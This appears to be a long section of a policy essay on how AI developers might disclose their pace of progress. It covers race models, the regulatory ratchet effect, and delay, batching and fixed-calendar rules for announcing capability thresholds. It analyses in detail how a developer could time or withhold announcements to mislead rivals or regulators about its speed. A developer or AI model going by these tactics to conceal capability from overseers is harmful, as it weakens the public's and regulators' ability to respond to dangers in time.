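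Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states believe it is high when they expect rapid progress or feel certain about the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on the Manhattan Project.

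If the same is true of AI, an announcement of fast, steady progress could inform a rival about the gap and also persuade it that effort reliably produces results, which would make the race seem more decisive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) supports this concern with a model of two countries that can race to superintelligence or agree to pause. Confidence that superintelligence is possible encourages them to race. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither country is sure that it could win.

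### What the Cold War cases show

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical races. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the United States would decide it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles quickly. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the boast might have worked if Soviet leaders had backed it with proof.

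The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, was a real demonstration by a rival that was only slightly ahead. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite program as urgent, but he then gave it priority, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons program and built six bombs by 1990 without setting off a race.

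These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. The boast and the satellite came from the same country in the same month, so it is hard to tell how much of the missile program was a reaction to each. The cases were also chosen to illustrate a theory rather than to test it. The missile race still shows that an unverified claim of speed can provoke a rival without discouraging it.

### A rival that learns about speed

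In both models, teams learn about levels of capability and make a single choice about safety. A rival that also knows how fast developers are progressing can predict how the gap will change. At month 20, the two developers from the running example look evenly matched to an observer who knows only their levels. But if they continue at the speeds of their last intervals, 2.5 and 1.0 units a month, they will be 15 units apart by month 30.

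The slower developer might conclude that it can't win and stop competing, or it might cut back on safety immediately, while it still has a chance. Which is more likely should depend on how soon someone can win the race. A last-minute sprint won't help if winning is still years away. But if reaching the next threshold might be enough to win, the slower developer has the strongest reason to sprint just when it learns that it is about to fall behind.

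*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a race lasting several rounds. Participants chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development, and the researchers varied the maximum risk across three treatments. The unsafe choices followed the state of the competition rather than the level of risk or the participants' own attitudes to risk. This is some evidence for the sprint, but the participants were individuals in a simplified game, and a company has lawyers, investors and staff who may restrain it.

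A laggard can also hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. News that the leader has slowed down could therefore be more dangerous than news that it has sped up, because the laggard learns that it could catch up.

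Rivals may also negotiate. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcer as long as both sides prefer it to a race. When the rewards of leading are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. Both sides need to know the gap to tell whether a deal is possible, and how fast each is moving to tell whether it will last.

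Secrecy causes a different problem once companies have agreed to slow down. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), any firm's progress raises a shared risk of disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if its rivals stopped. If the firms can't reliably see what the others are doing, they enter a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the others will quit first. A developer that wants its rivals to honor common limits therefore has a reason to let them see its pace.

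The clearest recent case of a rival's response to such data is encouraging. After OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's curve within two weeks and described this as "responding in kind". Kocourek's model of patent races predicts that a firm will instead keep quiet once its rival has revealed a breakthrough. The model may not apply, because both companies were discussing how to slow down and their figures revealed no breakthrough. Kaplan's reply also doesn't show whether either company worked faster afterwards.

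### The ratchet effect

A regulator can respond to speed by asking for more, and a developer that expects this has the incentive to look slow that economists call the ratchet effect. (Armstrong and colleagues use the same phrase for something else, a race in which teams keep cutting safety in response to one another.)

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calculated how much this weakens a reward. A firm earns b for every unit of output above its target. The planner then raises the next target by a fraction k of the excess. If y is output and q is the target, the rule is

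next target = q + k(y − q)

Suppose the firm produces one extra unit this year and then returns to its original plan. It earns b immediately. Next year's target is higher by k, so the firm loses bk compared with what it would have earned. That also leaves a smaller excess for the planner to build on, so in the following year the target is higher by only k(1 − k), then by k(1 − k)², and so on. With a discount rate of r per period, the losses add up to

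b × [k/(1 + r) + k(1 − k)/(1 + r)² + k(1 − k)²/(1 + r)³ + …] = b × k/(r + k)

Subtracting this from the original b leaves

b × r/(r + k)

With r = 0.1 and k = 0.4, the later targets are higher by 0.4, 0.24, 0.144 and so on. The discounted losses come to 0.8b, so the extra unit is worth only a fifth of b. A firm that didn't discount the future would gain nothing from the extra unit.

Under the formula, more frequent reviews also make the problem worse. A discount rate of 10% a year is about 2.4% a quarter. If the planner keeps k at 0.4 but revises the target every quarter, the extra unit is worth only about 6% of b to the firm, because it starts raising the firm's targets sooner.

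A planner can reduce the effect by basing a shared target on the average output of several firms. With five firms, one firm's extra unit raises the average by only a fifth of a unit, so its later losses fall from 0.8b to 0.16b. It keeps 84% of the reward, and its competitors bear most of the loss from the higher target. This suggests that AI rules based on the whole industry's pace would give each developer less reason to look slow than rules based on its own pace. The benefit would shrink if one company accounted for most of the progress, or if the companies agreed to hold back together.

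### Why a promise from the regulator matters

In Weitzman's model, the planner follows a fixed rule that discourages output. Later economists argued that a planner would use such a rule because it can't commit to ignoring what it learns.

*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies a planner who sets a bonus scheme, observes the firm's output and then sets a new scheme. Only the firm knows how productive it is. The planner would like to promise beforehand not to use the first result against the firm, but once it has the result, it does better by breaking the promise. A productive firm expects this and may imitate an unproductive one, unless the planner pays it enough at the start to make honesty worthwhile.

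Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, proved a stronger result for a regulator facing a firm whose efficiency could lie anywhere in a continuous range. Without commitment, no first-period contract can get every type of firm to reveal its efficiency. If every type did, the regulator would leave the firm no surplus in the second period. A firm could then pretend to be slightly less efficient than it was, which would cost it almost nothing in the first period and leave it a profit in the second. A large payment up front doesn't fully solve the problem, because an inefficient firm could take the money and leave.

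If the firm's efficiency didn't change and the regulator could commit for both periods, the regulator would do best to offer the same contract twice and ignore what it had learned. That is hard to accept in AI, where a regulator monitors firms partly to respond to dangers nobody foresaw. A more realistic commitment would specify the response to each speed of progress in advance, but let the regulator change course for other reasons, such as a serious accident.

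### Ratchets in the laboratory

*Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems* (Cooper, Kagel and colleagues, 1999) tested the ratchet effect in China, with students and with managers who had dealt with planners in their own jobs. Some participants played firms, who learned privately whether they were productive and chose one of seven output levels. Others played planners, who saw the output and set an easy or a tough target. A productive firm's best output was level 5 if its choice didn't affect the target. But it earned more by producing at level 2, the best level for an unproductive firm, if that persuaded the planner to set an easy target.

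At first, most participants didn't play strategically, and managers behaved much like students. They gradually learned to hold back as they gained experience. Managers held back more when the instructions referred to firms and planners instead of using neutral terms, while the wording made little difference to students. So participants held back least when they were new to the game or didn't recognize it as a familiar one. AI developers and their regulators have little experience of each other, but both employ people who know how regulation works elsewhere, so they may learn faster than the participants did.

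*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which competition weakened the effect even more. Workers knew their own ability, and firms could change the terms of employment after seeing their output. Able workers often limited their output when there was no competition, but competition nearly eliminated this behavior, whether the market favored the firms or the workers.

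AI developers compete intensely for investors and staff, who want evidence of fast progress. This competition should counteract the incentive to look slow. But a country usually has only one regulator, so a developer that reveals its speed can't seek better terms from another unless it moves to another country. A developer has most reason to look slow in a confidential report that only the regulator reads, because it can still look fast to everyone else.

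### Whether AI developers face a ratchet

If crossing a threshold quickly leads to stricter duties or prompts a rival to speed up, a developer can gain by testing late, announcing late or redefining the threshold. This is an inference from the theory, and no published evidence establishes that an AI developer has done any of these things to avoid those consequences.

Developers would have some incentive to delay officially crossing a threshold even without a ratchet. If a law requires expensive safeguards at a threshold and never changes, a developer still saves money for every month it hasn't officially crossed. The ratchet adds a second incentive, because a fast crossing this year leads to harsher rules next year. If the regulator commits to not tightening the rules, it removes only this second incentive. To address the first, it needs to control when tests take place or make compliance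 cheaper.

Disputes about thresholds don't reveal motives. When METR questioned Anthropic's finding about its July models, the estimates were so close to the threshold that honest researchers could disagree, but a company trying to avoid the threshold might have reported the same finding. By contrast, OpenAI announced its finding about Astra within a day, although it paused work as a result. A company mainly concerned with looking slow would probably have run more tests first.

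A threshold's wording can also determine whether fast progress now makes the threshold harder to reach later. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording it doesn't, because both measure acceleration against a fixed period in the past. If they compared each year with the one before, a fast year would make the next doubling harder to reach, and a developer that wanted to avoid the threshold would have reason to exaggerate its speed in the earlier year.

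The choice of baseline would matter even more under a legal speed limit. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed such a limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as one of five principles for legislation. He wants it to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. If the law set the limit as a multiple of each company's recent speed, companies would want to look fast while the regulator measured the baseline and slow afterwards. A single limit for all companies would remove the incentive to look fast, but companies would still want to look slow once the limit applied.

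### The argument over publishing the pace

Amodei argues that a leading company can push others to improve their practices by developing AI carefully and explaining its risks in public. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The plan includes detailed public analyses of risk because they help society oversee the companies. He also wants governments and industry to set the pace of progress together, which would be difficult if only the companies knew how fast progress was.

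Anthropic proposed three measurements for this purpose in September 2026. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that labs should "minimize the gap" between what they know and what the public knows. One of the measurements tracks computing power, which Anthropic considers especially useful for a pacing agreement because it is among the easiest inputs to verify. The company published its own figures and said that outside evaluators would monitor them, but it expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate on slowing down.

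METR says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and it has published a proposal for doing this better for the risk of losing control of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, gives her own reasons for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that companies can't agree on safety standards until they know in detail what the others are doing. Published evidence would also let outside scientists contribute, and they have less to gain than company employees from going faster. Finally, it would let readers judge whether an evaluator had done a good job. An evaluator that published only its verdict could be too friendly to the company without anyone noticing.

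The case for withholding starts from the same facts. Cotra observes that competitors learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, because law and custom make it hard to share details privately. She wants these documents to spread safety methods, but they would also spread methods for making AI more capable. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment for this reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some of the company's safety information would help people with malicious aims, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive.

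News of fast progress may also encourage a race, even if it contains no useful methods. Mowshowitz reports that METR's estimate of a roughly doubled pace led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner. Publication is meant to inform readers in this way, but they include managers at rival companies. In another piece, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company trying to lead the race to the top is also racing to superintelligence, and so induces others to do both. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that being ahead accelerates the field.

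Much of the disagreement comes from treating the pace of progress and the methods behind it as one secret. A rival that learns Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before doesn't learn how to do the same. It may learn that doubling is possible, which could be valuable, but nostalgebraist could already see such doublings at OpenAI and Anthropic in public scores. Disclosing the pace would mostly add how fast the unreleased models are improving. Withholding the methods is therefore easier to justify than withholding the pace.

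### Deciding whom to tell

Rivals can read anything a developer publishes, so it has to choose between publishing how fast it is progressing and telling a regulator or outside evaluator in confidence.

Publishing is usually better if rivals are far apart, if luck still plays a large part, or if the companies are trying to agree on a slower pace. It is most dangerous when hostile rivals are close together and each believes that a small lead will decide the outcome. A developer might reasonably publish less in that case, though rivals who can estimate each other's speed from released models may already know they are close. If a developer does publish, a ratio with a baseline and a margin of error would serve most readers better than a vague boast, which may lead rivals to assume the highest plausible speed, as the Americans did in 1957.

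Confidential access is a good way to share the details needed to check a speed estimate. Anthropic gives METR employee-like access, intending to close the gap between what the evaluators and the company know. Confidentiality protects the methods but, as METR complained, readers then have to rely on the evaluators' judgment.

A regulator that asks developers to report their speed of progress confidentially should publish how it plans to respond to each range of speeds before it receives the first report. Otherwise, developers will have to guess how an honest answer will be used against them, and the fastest will have the most reason to delay testing.

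## Delaying announcements

A developer that has decided to announce when its models cross capability thresholds can still choose how long to delay each announcement. If it commits to a delay rule in advance, voluntarily or because a regulator requires it, it can no longer pick a convenient day for each announcement, and observers who know the rule can account for the delay.

The table applies four such rules to the running example, in which the developer crosses thresholds at months 0, 10, 16 and 20.

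| Rule | Announcements (month) | Intervals (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant delay of 3 months | 3, 13, 19, 23 | 10, 6, 4 |
| Random delay of 0 to 6 months (one possible draw) | 4, 12, 19, 25 | 8, 7, 6 |
| Wait for the next crossing | 10, 16, 20, then the month of the fifth crossing | 6, 4, then unknown |
| Minimum gap of 10 months | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 10, 10, 10 |

A constant delay doesn't change the intervals between announcements, but it hides the developer's current level. When the third announcement appears at month 19, the developer is already 7.5 units past the third threshold. An observer who knows about the delay can estimate most of this gap by assuming that the developer kept up its last known speed of 1.67 units a month, which leaves an error of 2.5 units. The delay distorts only the interval in which it begins. If the developer had adopted it just after month 10, the public would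 have seen an interval of nine months instead of six.

Under the random rule, the developer draws a delay for each crossing, with every length from 0 to 6 months equally likely. Each delay has a standard deviation of 6/√12, or about 1.7 months. An interval has a random delay at each end, so the error in its apparent length has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.7, or 2.4 months, which is large compared with the later intervals. The last interval is actually 4 months and the one before it 6, but the last will look at least as long as the other about 34% of the time. In the table's draw, the developer seems to speed up by a third, when it actually sped up by a factor of 2.5.

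The blur has limits, though. The last interval will look as long as the first only one time in 24. The whole 20-month span also has just two random ends, so its error is still 2.4 months. An observer who divides 30 units by the announced span will get an average speed between 1.3 and 1.7 units a month about two-thirds of the time. (One time in 18, the draw would put the fourth announcement before the third. Announcing the fourth gives away the third, so both would come out together.)

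The error from delays also shrinks faster over time than the error from random variation in progress. After 20 months at 1.5 units a month, delays produce an error of about 12% in the average speed, and random variation produces about 15%. After 80 months, the figures are 3% and 7%.

If the developer announces each threshold only when it crosses the next, the announcement dates are the crossing dates shifted by one threshold. The announcement of the third threshold at month 20 therefore means that the developer has just crossed the fourth. Readers who don't know the rule will place the developer 10 units too low, but will still see the intervals shrink from six months to four. The rule's drawback is that each delay lasts as long as the next crossing takes, so a developer that reached a dangerous threshold and then got stuck would never announce it.

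A minimum gap of 10 months between announcements hides the acceleration completely. The public sees an announcement every 10 months and calculates a steady speed of 1 unit a month. But the developer announces its month-16 crossing at month 20 and its month-20 crossing at month 30. If it keeps crossing a threshold every four months, it will announce the month-24 crossing at month 40 and the month-28 crossing at month 50, so the lag grows by six months each time. By month 40, it will have crossed four thresholds that the public doesn't know about. An observer who knows the rule can infer that the developer is moving at 1 unit a month or faster, but can't tell how much faster.

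### Why a capped delay can't hide the long-run speed

The minimum gap hides the developer's speed only because the lag can grow without limit. If no delay can exceed a fixed number of months, B, the average speed calculated from announcements must approach the true average over time.

To prove this, let T be the time between the first crossing and the nth, and L the distance between those two thresholds. The true average speed is L/T. If the developer announces the first crossing after a delay of d₁ and the nth after a delay of dₙ, the time between the two announcements is T + dₙ − d₁. The announced average speed is therefore

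L / (T + dₙ − d₁)

Both delays lie between 0 and B, so their difference lies between −B and B. Once T is larger than B, it follows that

T / (T + B) ≤ announced speed / true speed ≤ T / (T − B)

As T grows, both ends of this range approach 1. If the true average settles at some value, the announced average settles at the same value.

The proof doesn't depend on how the developer chooses its delays, which could be constant, random, or chosen each time to mislead the public. Skipping some thresholds doesn't hide the developer's long-run speed either, as long as the announcements continue and observers know how far apart the announced thresholds are. To hide it, the developer has to let its delays grow without limit or stop announcing.

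A cap on the lag limits the distortion more tightly as time passes. With a cap of six months, the announced average in the running example could be anywhere from 1.15 to 2.14 units a month after 20 months, but it must be within about 11% of the true average after five years and within about 5% after ten. A developer that wanted to look 10% slower than it was would need to lengthen its lag by a tenth of a month every month, so it could do this for five years before reaching the cap.

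Acceleration is easier to hide than average speed, because measuring it requires comparing two periods, each with its own error. Suppose an observer compares two successive three-year periods, again with a six-month cap. A developer moving at a constant speed could seem to have sped up by a factor of 1.4 or slowed to 0.71 of its earlier speed. A true doubling would appear as a factor between 1.4 and 2.8. A regulator that wants the public to be able to detect a doubling within a year or two would therefore need a much shorter cap.

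### Persuading an audience to wait

Economists have worked out the best delay rules for several situations, but the designers in their models want to influence what an audience does rather than hide the speed of progress. In *Beeps*, Ely (2017) studied someone who privately watches a process unfold and sends messages to an audience that must decide when to act. Horner and Skrzypacz retell the main example in a survey of research on learning and information.

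A researcher clears her inbox and starts work. Emails arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour. She stops to check as soon as she thinks the probability that an email is waiting exceeds p*. A designer controls when her computer beeps and wants to keep her working as long as possible. The researcher knows the rule that the computer follows.

If the computer never beeps, the probability that an email has arrived rises as 1 − e^(−λt). It reaches p* after

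t* = −ln(1 − p*) / λ

hours, and she stops. If the computer beeps whenever an email arrives, she can work without worry until she hears it. Better still is a beep that sounds t* hours after an email arrives. When she hears nothing, she knows that the inbox was empty t* hours ago. An email could have come since then, but the probability of that is exactly p*, so she keeps working. The formula for random beeps below comes from Ely's online appendix (2016), where z is the share of emails that trigger a beep.

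| Rule | Average time before she stops | With one email an hour and p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Never beep | t* | 42 minutes |
| Beep immediately | 1/λ | 60 minutes |
| Beep for a random 80% of emails | (1 − (1 − p*)^(z/(1−z))) / (λz) | 70 minutes |
| Beep after a delay of t* | 1/λ + t* | 102 minutes |

The same arithmetic applies to a rival that will start a crash program once it thinks a developer has probably crossed a threshold. If a crossing takes 10 months on average, the rival waits an average of 10 months when the developer announces promptly and 16.9 months when the developer announces 6.9 months late.

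Small changes to the problem change the best rule. If the researcher checks only when she thinks at least two emails are waiting, Ely finds that the delay should shorten over time. With the figures in the table, it starts at about 1.7 hours and falls toward 0.7. Later in the day, she is almost sure one email has arrived, so she needs less time to suspect a second.

In another variation, the researcher works 25% better when she is certain that the inbox is empty. The designer therefore reassures her at first by letting her be sure that there is no email as long as no message comes. Eventually the computer sends an ambiguous message, which it sometimes does even when nothing has arrived. A period of silence follows, and then the usual delayed beeps. AI developers may have a similar reason to publish early statements that a model is below a threshold, if such statements keep investors or regulators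 calm.

A designer with two audiences may want to tell them at different times. In Ely's example, a bank has two depositors, and a run happens only once both have withdrawn their money. One depositor should learn of trouble after a fixed delay. The other should learn immediately if the trouble starts late and after a long delay if it starts early. If trouble arrives after 10 months on average and p* is 50%, this schedule prevents a run for the first 11 months. A developer might want to do the same with two rivals, but it would have to inform them privately, since both can read a public announcement.

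### Promising the truth later

Ely's researcher reacts when her belief passes a fixed level and doesn't plan ahead. Farhadi and Teneketzis point out that a researcher who does plan ahead would do better to vary that level over time. If she expects accurate news next month, she has a reason to wait, so a designer can persuade her to wait by promising to report truthfully later. That explains their optimal rule, in which the designer first stays silent, then sends a partly random message, and finally tells the truth.

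Their algorithm can be applied to a developer that starts below a threshold and has a 10% chance of crossing it each month. A rival loses 1 point if it reacts before the crossing, and 0.1 points for each month that it reacts late. With no information, the rival does best to react in month 8. If the developer commits to the optimal rule, the rival waits through 14 months of silence. In month 15, a developer that has crossed the threshold says so with 64% probability, and from month 16 it always tells the truth. The rival waits 16.6 months on average before reacting, compared with 10 if the developer announces the crossing promptly and 7 if it always stays silent.

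Liu (2021), in *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards*, reached a similar rule from a different starting point. The head of a laboratory knows whether a project will help a young researcher's career and wants the researcher to work on it either way. If the head is less patient than the researcher, the head does best to say nothing for as long as the researcher will tolerate and then reveal everything.

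Suppose the researcher thinks the project has a one in three chance of being good, and that finishing a good project would gain as much as finishing a bad one would lose. Without the promise of information, the researcher would refuse to start. If the work takes a year on average and the researcher discounts the future at 10% a year, Liu's formulas imply that the head can promise to reveal whether the project is good in seven and a half months, and the researcher will work until then.

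A patient head may do better by revealing the truth at a random time instead. If good projects tend to finish sooner, a long wait makes the researcher pessimistic. The head can prevent this by choosing the random time so that continued silence is neither good news nor bad.

Other studies confirm that patience matters. Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh (2024), in *Getting the Agent to Wait*, found that an impatient expert who wants to hold someone's attention reveals information late and all at once, while an impatient audience leads to gradual disclosure. Chen and Liu (2026) traced the choice between gradual and one-time disclosure to how the designer weighs the average stopping time against its riskiness. But silence followed by full disclosure isn't always best. In one example from *Contracting over persistent information* (2020), disclosure at a random time is better than disclosure after a fixed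 number of periods, because the ideal wait is slightly longer than two periods and no whole number of periods matches it.

### Reporting only the later milestones

A designer can also leave the early steps out of its reports. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) models a startup with a two-stage project, such as a prototype followed by a finished product. An investor pays a fixed amount each month and can withdraw at any time. The startup wants the funding to last as long as possible, and it proposes the reporting terms before either side knows how the project will go.

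If the project looks promising enough, the startup reports only its completion, and reports it late. The prospect of that news is enough to keep the investor paying, so the startup never has to admit that the prototype is overdue. Senkov suggests that it could justify the delay by saying that it needs to recheck its data. (If the project looks so good that the investor would pay until the final deadline anyway, the startup reports nothing.)

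When a project is less promising, the startup has to disclose more to keep the investor. It reports completion as soon as it happens and sets an interim deadline, when it will admit if the prototype isn't ready so that the investor can stop funding the project. The startup sets this deadline as late as it can without driving the investor away.

Applied to AI, the rule for a promising project would produce few dated announcements. If the developer in the running example promptly announced only its first and fourth thresholds, an observer could calculate the correct average speed of 1.5 units a month but would have no evidence of acceleration. An interim deadline would provide some evidence. A statement at month 12 that the developer had passed the second threshold but not the third would show that it covered less than 20 units in the first 12 months and at least 10 in the next eight.

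Disclosure rules can also affect how much information people produce. *Endogenous Information Design and Informational Evolution* (Tian, 2026) studies organizations in which the use of information affects people's willingness to produce it. Under some conditions, the best policy is secrecy followed by full transparency, even though the withheld information would have been useful. An AI developer that had to publish every test result immediately might run fewer tests, which would make it harder to establish when its models crossed capability thresholds.

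### Why these rules may reveal speed

In the models of Ely, Farhadi and Teneketzis, and Senkov, the audience already knows how fast events tend to happen. The email researcher knows the average rate of arrival, the rival knows that the monthly chance of a crossing is 10%, and the investor knows how long each stage usually takes. They are uncertain only about whether the event has happened yet. The designer therefore has no reason to hide the speed, and the rule that best influences the audience in these models may hide it poorly from an audience that doesn't know it.

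Ely's best rule for the basic email problem is a constant delay, which preserves the intervals between events. But the best delay is proportional to the average time between events, so if the developer's pace changes, the rule can exaggerate the change. With p* at 50%, the best delay is 0.69 times that average. Suppose the developer in the running example sets each delay at 0.69 times its latest interval, starting with a delay of 6.9 months. It will make its announcements at months 6.9, 16.9, 20.2 and 22.8, which are 10, 3.2 and 2.6 months apart. The developer will seem to have become almost four times as fast, when the true factor is 2.5.

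The rule of Farhadi and Teneketzis hides more. In the example above, 77% of developers would cross the threshold by month 15, and all of them would announce it in month 15 or 16, so observers could infer very little about when each had crossed. Any developer that crossed later would announce it promptly, so observers would know exactly when it had crossed.

A rule that hides a developer's speed can be bad at delaying a rival's reaction. The minimum gap of 10 months makes progress look steady to anyone who takes the announcement dates at face value. But suppose a rival knows that crossings now take four months on average, and will react once another crossing is more likely than not. It will react after 2.8 months of silence, long before the next announcement. A well-chosen constant delay would delay the reaction longer.

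### The costs of delay

The most serious harm from delaying announcements is that people respond to dangers late. This matters more when progress is faster, and the delay may be hiding how fast it is. A six-month delay leaves the public 6 units behind if progress is 1 unit a month, but 15 units behind if it is 2.5 units a month, which is more than the distance between two thresholds. A limit in months that seems safe when a regulator sets it can therefore become dangerous if progress speeds up. The regulator could also require the developer to announce each threshold before crossing the next one, although the timing of these announcements would reveal more about the developer's speed.

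Horner and Skrzypacz describe a model by Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov in which a firm sells a product, such as a medical device, while a regulator decides whether to recall it. Both would want to recall an unsafe product, but the firm is willing to wait longer for proof. The firm controls an additional test and must disclose the result if it runs the test. When the disagreement is small, the firm postpones the test and then reveals everything. Disclosure is "inefficiently late" for the regulator, who regrets having waited if the news is bad. When the disagreement is large, the firm releases just enough information to prevent a recall, and the regulator is no better off than without the test.

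That firm can't commit to future disclosures. If it could, it would do best to reveal everything at once after a delay, even when the disagreement is large, according to *Persuading the Principal to Wait*. But commitment doesn't necessarily help the audience. In the example based on Farhadi and Teneketzis, the rival reacts 6.6 months late on average and expects to lose 0.66 points, the same loss as if the developer had told it nothing. Prompt announcements would have reduced that loss to zero. If the audience were a regulator responsible for public safety, the developer's gain would come entirely at the public's expense.

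A developer can reduce the danger by telling the regulator immediately and delaying only the public announcement, but some people who need the warning would still have to wait. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra partly for security specialists, many of whom work outside government.

Long delays also make leaks more likely. If each month of secrecy carries a 5% risk of a leak, the chance of one before the announcement is 14% with a three-month delay and 40% with a ten-month delay. Under the minimum gap, the developer in the running example keeps its first five crossings secret for a combined 30 months, so the chance of at least one leak is nearly 80%. A leak also does more damage under that rule because one true crossing date can expose the growing backlog, whereas a leak under a constant three-month delay reveals only what the public would have learned within three months.

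Fear of leaks can become an excuse for secrecy. Senkov notes that Theranos, the blood-testing startup, used this argument to limit what investors could learn about its progress.

Discovering a lag should do little harm to trust if the developer had published its delay rule. The models above all assume that the audience knows the rule, so they don't support delaying in secret. A developer caught delaying in secret would find it harder to reassure anyone later, because its silence would no longer be good evidence of a slowdown, even if it really had slowed down.

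Observers also need a reason to believe that the developer will keep to its published rule. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) shows that a sender who moves the goalposts in small steps doesn't need formal commitment. For other cases, Liu suggests a contract that an outside evaluator reviews, or reliance on the designer's reputation. An auditor could hold timestamped test logs and certify that each announcement came within the permitted delay. The auditor would have to keep the crossing dates confidential, because anyone who had them could calculate the true intervals and undo even a random delay.

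## Batching announcements and fixing the dates

A developer can report on fixed dates instead of setting a delay for each crossing. It might publish a list of all the thresholds its models have crossed so far at the end of every June and December. It would then announce all crossings from the previous six months together, and publish even when there are no new ones.

If developers report on fixed dates, they can't delay an announcement until the market improves or a rival has bad news, and observers no longer have to guess whether silence means that nothing happened. But observers also lose the exact date of each crossing and know only that it happened between the last report that didn't list it and the first one that did. In return, they get a dated negative finding for every threshold not yet crossed, which developers otherwise provide only occasionally.

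Batching announcements on fixed dates works only if each report describes the developer's position on a cut-off day and omits the dates when thresholds were crossed. A report that lists those dates still reveals the true intervals between crossings, a few months later.

The developer also keeps some discretion because it still decides when to test. Suppose a model probably crosses a threshold in the last week of June. If the developer waits until the first week of July to run the decisive test, the result goes in the December report instead of the June one, so delaying the test by a week delays the announcement by six months. A regulator that wants to prevent this has to fix the test dates as well.

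### How much a window conceals

The information that observers lose can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and picking out one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits. Within a given year, a date known to the day therefore carries at most log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, while a date known only to the quarter carries at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

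These are upper limits. An observer who already expected a crossing in the autumn learns less from hearing that it happened in October. Most of the bits in a date also have nothing to do with speed, since whether a training run finished on a Tuesday or a Thursday is mostly luck.

The earlier example, in which an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be fast or slow, shows how large the difference is. Waits between crossings are exponentially distributed, averaging 4 months for fast developers and 12 for slow ones. Because the observer is choosing between only two possibilities, no date can supply more than one bit about which is true, and the date of the next crossing supplies far less on average.

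| Precision of the date | Most it can say about the day within a year | Average information about fast or slow |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 8.5 bits | 0.173 bits |
| Quarter | 2 bits | 0.170 bits |
| Half-year | 1 bit | 0.161 bits |
| Year | 0 bits | 0.132 bits |

The last column counts the windows from the previous crossing. Using quarters instead of exact days removes over 75% of the information about the date but only about 2% of the information about speed. Even annual windows keep about 75% of the information about speed. The windows would remove more of it if progress were more regular, as in the Brownian model, because exact dates would then contain more information about speed.

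### The running example on a calendar

The developer in the running example crosses its second, third and fourth thresholds at months 10, 16 and 20. If it reports every six months and doesn't reach the fifth threshold before month 24, its reports at months 6, 12, 18 and 24 will show totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 thresholds crossed after the first.

By month 24, an observer knows that the developer has covered at least 30 units but fewer than 40, so its average speed over the two years was between 1.25 and 1.67 units a month. The true average up to the fourth threshold was 1.5, which lies in that range.

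The reports no longer show the acceleration, though. A developer that crossed a threshold every 7.5 months, at months 7.5, 15 and 22.5, would publish the same four reports. So would any developer with a steady interval of more than 6 months and no more than 8. A developer that was slowing down, with crossings at months 6.5, 12.5 and 23.5, would also report 0, 1, 2 and 3.

With annual reports, the observer sees one further threshold at month 12 and three at month 24.

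| What the observer can conclude at month 24 | Reports every six months | Reports every year |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed over the 24 months | 1.25 to 1.67 | 1.25 to 1.67 |
| Average speed up to the latest crossing | 1.25 to 1.67 | 1.25 to 2.5 |
| Steady intervals that fit | 6 to 8 months | 6 to 8 months |
| Length of the first interval | 6 to 12 months | 0 to 12 months |
| Length of the second interval | 0 to 12 months | 0 to 24 months |

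Halving the number of reports doesn't affect the first row, because the spacing of the thresholds, not the frequency of the reports, limits that estimate. After T months, the range is always 10/T units a month wide, so it shrinks from 0.42 after two years to 0.17 after five and 0.08 after ten.

The average speed measured up to the latest crossing does depend on the reporting calendar, but the effect shrinks as the record gets longer. If the latest crossing first appears in the report at month 60, half-yearly reports place it between months 54 and 60, so the fastest speed that fits is 11% above the slowest. With annual reports, the difference is 25%. After ten years, the differences fall to about 5% and 11%. A fixed calendar delays an announcement by at most one reporting period, so the earlier proof about capped delays applies.

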